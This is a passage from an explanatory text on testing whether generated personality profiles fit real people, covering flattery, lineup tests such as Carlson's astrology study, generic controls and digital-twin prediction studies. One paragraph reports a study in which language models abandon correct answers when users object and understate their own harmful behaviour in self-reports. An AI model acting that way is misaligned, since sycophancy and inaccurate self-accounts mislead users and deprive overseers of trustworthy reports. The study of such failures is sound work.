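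An experiment also shows the effect of flattery. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had 238 people fill in questionnaires about astrology and personality and play a simulated investment game. They then read predictions about their future investing, supposedly from an AI system, astrology and personality psychology. The predictions were fictitious, and each participant got favourable or unfavourable ones at random.

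For women with a bachelor's degree, the reference group, the estimated validity rating of a favourable AI prediction was 5.10 on a seven-point scale. Unfavourable predictions scored 1.19 points lower. Astrology scored 0.66 points lower than AI, while personality psychology scored about the same as AI. Whether a prediction was favourable therefore affected its rating more than its supposed source did. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee, 2024), a thesis on the same participants, reports that favourable predictions also seemed more personal, reliable and useful.

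A tendency to think things through had no significant effect on how valid people found the AI predictions. Since none of the predictions was genuine, the study can't show how much higher an accurate one would have scored. It does show that a pleasant description with no basis can get a rating of 5 out of 7.

### Lineups

In a lineup, a judge sees one person and several descriptions, or one description and several people, and picks the best match instead of deciding whether a single description fits. A Barnum statement fits all the candidates equally well, so it doesn't help the judge choose.

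Shawn Carlson's test of astrology is a good model. Carlson (1983), in *Double-Blind Test of Astrology*, worked with respected astrologers so that they couldn't later dismiss the test as unfair. *Nature* published the results in 1985 as *A double-blind test of astrology*. In the main part, astrologers received a person's natal chart, which shows the positions of the planets at birth, and three people's results from a standard 480-question personality questionnaire. They had to pick the results that belonged to the person whose chart they had. Guessing would be right a third of the time, and the astrologers had predicted they would be right at least half the time. They were right in 34% of 116 attempts.

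Some critics have since reanalysed the data and found that the astrologers did marginally better than chance (p = 0.054, where p is the probability that guessing would do at least as well). Even if the critics are right, the effect is too small to be useful for describing anyone.

Most of the work in a lineup goes into removing clues that have nothing to do with the question. Carlson's precautions carry over to a profile of Ms Pell:

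| Problem | Carlson's precaution | For a profile of Ms Pell |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts reveal the answer | Descriptions left out ages and star signs | Remove her start date and the bicycle |
| Layout reveals the answer | Same headings and length limit for everyone | Same length and order of topics |
| Some descriptions appeal to everybody | A control group chose from the same texts, none of them their own | People who know a different archivist choose from the same profiles |
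| The organiser gives hints | Code numbers, with the key in someone else's hands | The same |
| The organiser reinterprets the result | Predictions and threshold fixed in advance | The same |

In another part of the experiment, volunteers tried to pick the astrologer's description of themselves out of three, and 34% succeeded. A control group saw the same three texts, though none was about them, and 45% picked the one that belonged to the volunteer. Carlson attributed the control group's result to chance. If the volunteers had scored 45% and there had been no control group, someone might have taken it for a success.

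The volunteers couldn't recognise their own questionnaire results either. They picked the right profile 45% of the time, but the control group picked the same profile 42% of the time. Carlson therefore drew no conclusion about astrology from the volunteers' choices, since people who can't recognise an accurate description of themselves might reject a description even if it were accurate. The judges for Ms Pell's profile should be colleagues or friends who know her well, and it would help to check first that they can pick out a description written by somebody close to her.

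To test what the chatbot added, an organiser could have it write profiles of Ms Pell and four other archivists from three facts each, then delete the facts. The other four should also be municipal archivists, because anyone could tell an archivist's profile from a scaffolder's. Suppose that 20 colleagues each choose one of the five profiles. By guessing, each has a 20% chance of being right, so about four will be. The probability of exactly k right answers is

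> C(20, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(20−k)

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of 20. Adding this up from 7 to 20 gives 8.7%, and from 8 to 20 gives 3.2%. By the usual standard of 5%, at least eight colleagues have to be right.

A description that contains some information can easily fail a test with a small lineup. The last column shows how often a lineup would reach the threshold if the judges' real accuracy were 40%, twice the chance level.

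| Choices, with five options each | Right by chance | Right answers needed | Chance of reaching this at 40% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 5 | 37% |
| 20 | 4 | 8 | 58% |
| 40 | 8 | 13 | 87% |

These figures assume that the judges' mistakes are independent, which is doubtful if they all see the same five profiles. If one profile describes its subject as quiet and Ms Pell is quiet, most of the 20 judges may choose it for that reason alone. There is then about a one-in-five chance that nearly all of them are right by luck. Testing the chatbot on 20 different people, with one judge for each, is safer. This would show whether its profiles generally fit their subjects, though not whether Ms Pell's does.

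In a more recent test, *Does astrology work?*, Greenberg, Ferretti and Travis M. (2024) showed 152 astrologers the answers that real people had given to 43 questions about their lives. For each of 12 people, the astrologers had to pick the right natal chart out of five. Guessing gives 2.4 right answers on average, and the astrologers as a group did no better, with nobody getting more than five of the 12 right.

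With that many people guessing, about three would normally get six or more right by luck, so requiring 11 for the $1,000 prize was sensible. The most experienced astrologers believed they had got ten right, on average. They agreed with one another on only 28% of their choices, compared with 20% for random choices. Researchers should therefore count right answers rather than rely on judges' confidence. They should also record how often judges agree, whatever the size of the lineup, because judges who can't agree are probably not responding to anything in the description.

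### Stories that match their instructions

Language models have done far better than the astrologers did in a lineup test. *Stories of Your Life as Others* (Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic, 2026) started with 290 real people who had filled in personality questionnaires. Claude Opus 4.6 turned each person's scores into a personality description of about 1,000 words. GPT-4.1 then played the person in a long interview about their life, which produced a story of roughly 8,000 words.

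Gemini 3 Flash removed the biographical facts from the personality descriptions. Models acting as judges then read each life story and tried to pick the description it was based on from a set of five. Over 870 trials, Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 79.4% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 79.0%, compared with 20% for guessing. Gemini 3 Flash reached 95.2%, but having edited the descriptions may have given it an advantage. A search of about 2.3 million words found no sentence that closely copied a question from the questionnaires, so the stories didn't simply repeat them.

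This is good evidence that a model can express a given personality in a long story, but not that the story describes the person's life. GPT-4.1 received the traits in its instructions, along with a few biographical facts, and made up scenes to illustrate them. The judges compared the story with those instructions, not with the person. By the same method, a judge would easily match Ms Pell's profile to her three facts, and the charter wouldn't count against the match because it suits an archivist.

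Wigler and colleagues also compared the life stories with real behaviour, using recordings of 248 participants in three-minute conversations with other people. Models rated ten features, such as warmth and vulnerability, in both the stories and the conversations. For nine of the ten, people whose stories scored higher also tended to score higher in conversation, but the correlations were only 0.13 to 0.27. Stronger correlations would be surprising, because a conversation that short shows little of anyone's character. Even so, someone who read a participant's life story would know only slightly more than a stranger about how that person talks.

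The four wrong descriptions in each lineup came from randomly chosen people, whose personalities would often be very different. Using similar people would make the test harder. An impressive lineup result is more convincing if the judges matched the description to something its writer never saw.

### A description of nobody in particular

A generic control uses a description written for no one in particular, rather than changing the subject as the swap test does. If the generic description scores as well as the personal one, the personal details have added nothing to the score.

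For Ms Pell, the user could ask the chatbot for a profile of "a municipal archivist" without giving any facts, and edit it to the same length as hers. People who know her then rate how well each profile fits her, without knowing which is which. If hers scores 7.4 out of 10 and the generic one 7.2, her profile is mostly a good description of archivists, though 7.4 alone would have looked like a success.

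In *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), such a control showed that language models asked about themselves had described AI assistants in general. Blandfort and Pawar asked models how often they would do things such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objects, and compared the predictions with what the models did. When the models could see the exact test questions, the correlation averaged 0.24. The same models' answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their own behaviour slightly better, at 0.28, and other models' answers about themselves did better still, at 0.35. Without these comparisons, the 0.24 would have suggested that models know a little about themselves. The models also understated their own harmful behaviour.

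In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) used a similar control for descriptions of people. They gave four older models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had the models fill in a personality questionnaire as each person, then repeated the test without the posts. For openness, a small Gemma model's average error on a five-point scale was 0.49 with the posts and 0.47 without them. The posts helped in some cases, such as reducing GPT-4's error for openness from 0.58 to 0.50, but the improvement was far from consistent across models and traits.

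The choice of control affects how good a result looks. Di Cursi and colleagues' main comparison was with a score drawn at random from the general population, which had an error of 0.68 for openness. That control is easy to beat, because if scores follow a bell curve, a random draw is off by about 1.4 times as much as guessing the average for everybody. They therefore also compared against the average.

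An average error can also hide which people a description fits badly. GPT-4's average error for openness was 0.50, but it was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of people and about 1.1 for the least open quarter. A description that drifts towards the typical person will fit typical people well, so a reader should try the control on someone unusual. If a chatbot's profile of an archivist who hates silence still describes her as enjoying it, the profile of Ms Pell deserves little trust on that point.

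### Predicting answers the writer never saw

A description that captures something about a person should help predict things about them that its writer didn't know. To test this, researchers hold back some of the person's answers, have a model predict them from everything else, and compare the predictions with the real answers. Many call the simulated person a digital twin.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, ran this kind of test with 1,052 American adults. Each person spoke with an AI interviewer for two hours about their life and views, then answered surveys and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later, they answered the same questions again. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 received different kinds of information about each person and predicted their answers to 150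 questions from the General Social Survey.

People don't always repeat their own answers, so 100% is an unrealistic target. The participants' second answers matched their first 79.5% of the time. Guessing the most common answer to every question, without knowing anything about the individual, would be right 59.3% of the time. The last column below shows how much of the gap between those two figures each method covered.

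| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | Below the starting point |
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 0% |
| A short paragraph by the person | 59.7% | 2% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 5% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

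The interviews clearly contained information about individuals. The short paragraph, which is closer to what most users give a chatbot, was hardly better than no information. This is discouraging for profiles like Ms Pell's, which start from even less.

Researchers sometimes divide a twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency instead. By that measure, the best twin scores 72.8/79.5, or 92%, but giving everybody the most common answer scores 75%. A high relative accuracy therefore means little without a generic prediction's score for comparison.

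Park and colleagues also compared the twins with a generic simulation that had no information about the person. Twins with only demographic details matched the generic simulation on 75% of answers and the real person on 61%. Twins with the interview and survey answers were closer to the real person, matching the person on 73% of answers and the generic simulation on 64%.

The held-back answers must not already appear in the interview. If an interviewee has mentioned going to church every Sunday, a model only has to read the interview to predict her answer about church attendance. Park and colleagues removed questions that overlapped too much with the interview, but the interviews still stated the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions, and gave some basis for inferring another four in ten. This is a fair test of whether a model can use an interview, but weaker evidence of how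 well it predicts answers on topics the interview never touched.

On the economic games, the extra information didn't help. With choices scaled from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographic details, 0.29 with the interview and survey answers, and 0.28 from guessing the average choice. What people say about themselves in an interview may not show how they behave when money is at stake.

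Results on new topics have been much weaker. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built digital twins of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences. They ran 19 new studies with the same people, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, and compared each person's responses with their twin's. Accuracy here is 1 minus the error as a share of the scale's range, so a prediction of 6 for someone who answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83.

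| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation with real responses |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| All the answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Hundreds of answers about someone raised accuracy by only 0.002 over demographic details alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The correlation improved, but only to 0.20, at which a twin would place someone on the correct side of the average about 56% of the time.

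The two studies agree more than they appear to. Park and colleagues used a newer model and asked mostly about attitudes that a survey or long interview would bring up. Peng and colleagues asked about unfamiliar situations, such as whether somebody would share a particular article. Together, the results suggest that a description based on a person's own words helps predict their views on related subjects, but helps much less in predicting what they will do in a new situation.

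*From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes a system that tries to show where its predictions about a person come from. It first identifies what a question depends on, then searches the person's earlier answers for evidence. It records which answers it used and in which direction each one moved the prediction. A reader could then see whether a prediction rests on something the person said or only on their age and party.

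A small version of this test needs no software. Ms Pell privately answers a dozen yes-or-no questions that neither she nor the user has discussed with the chatbot, such as whether she enjoys giving talks. One friend of the user predicts her answers from her profile, and another predicts them from the generic profile of an archivist. Only the questions on which the friends disagree count, because the others don't distinguish the profiles. Suppose they disagree on eight, and the friend using her profile is right on seven. If the profiles were equally good, her profile would do at least this well about 3.5% of the time (9 of the 256 possible outcomes). Without the comparison, a score of seven right answers out of twelve wouldn't show whether her profile fits her better than the generic one.

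### What each test misses

| Test | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the subject | Wrong facts the subject knows about | Barnum statements and flattery |
| Lineup | Descriptions that fit other people as well | Invented events that suit the subject |
| Generic control | Scores that any description would get | Which of the personal details are false |
| Held-out prediction | Descriptions that say nothing new about the person | False claims about the past |

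Ms Pell's charter could go undetected by all of these tests except the first. Suppose the chatbot guesses correctly that she is quiet and prefers paper. Her colleagues pick her profile from the lineup, it beats the generic profile, and it predicts that she dislikes giving talks. The charter is still in the text, and the sentences around it make it more believable. Tests of overall fit can't replace checking each claim for support, as factual precision does.

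Conversely, a profile that contains only her three facts has perfect factual precision but would predict almost nothing about her. That is fine for a short, honest profile unless somebody uses it to decide whether she would make a good public speaker. In that case, held-out prediction is the test that matters.

For most readers, a generic control is the easiest test to start with because it takes only one extra request. If the generic profile seems to fit the subject as well as the vivid description does, there is little point in organising a lineup.

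### Labelled invention

All these tests treat invention as a fault. Sui and colleagues argue that it can be useful when writing about people who barely appear in the archives, as long as it stays close to the evidence and isn't presented as fact. They take the idea from the scholar Saidiya Hartman, who proposed "critical fabulation" in 2008 as a way to write about enslaved people. It involves telling stories about what might have happened without claiming that it did. Institutions that kept records of slavery had little interest in the lives of the enslaved, so a historian who writes only what those records support repeats their omissions.

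To see whether models could help, Sui and colleagues chose 156 little-known people from a collection of Black writing. Most of them appeared rarely or not at all in the training text of the main models tested. The researchers used the documents to make a timeline of each person's life, then hid one event at a time and had models reconstruct it from the others. A reconstruction counted as correct if a program scored it as similar enough to the real event.

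The best model, GPT-5-chat, reached 59.7%, and most models stayed below 50%. Some matches may be stock events that would suit many of the 156 lives, so a generic control would make the figures easier to interpret. Models did best on the roles people held, at 45% on average, and worst on what people thought or felt, at 25%. Thoughts and feelings are also what make a portrait vivid, and readers can check them least often.

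Sui and colleagues want models to suggest several possibilities that a historian can then investigate, not to provide evidence about a particular life. A reconstruction that is wrong more often than right is worth very little as evidence, but it can still be worth investigating.

The main risk is that the label gets lost, as it did in Google's summary of *Encanto 2*. A notice at the top of a page is easy to separate from the text, so it is safer to put the label in the sentence itself. Suppose that only three records mention Hannah Voss, an invented laundress:

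> The only records of Hannah Voss are of her baptism in 1811, a fine for unpaid rent in 1834 and her burial in 1850. Nobody wrote down what happened at the hearing. We can imagine her telling the magistrate that the roof had leaked all winter, or saying nothing and paying with borrowed money.

Anyone who copies the last sentence also copies the words "we can imagine", and having two different versions makes it harder to mistake either for a fact. Voss left no other way to learn about the hearing, but a writer who wants to know whether Ms Pell found a charter can ask her.
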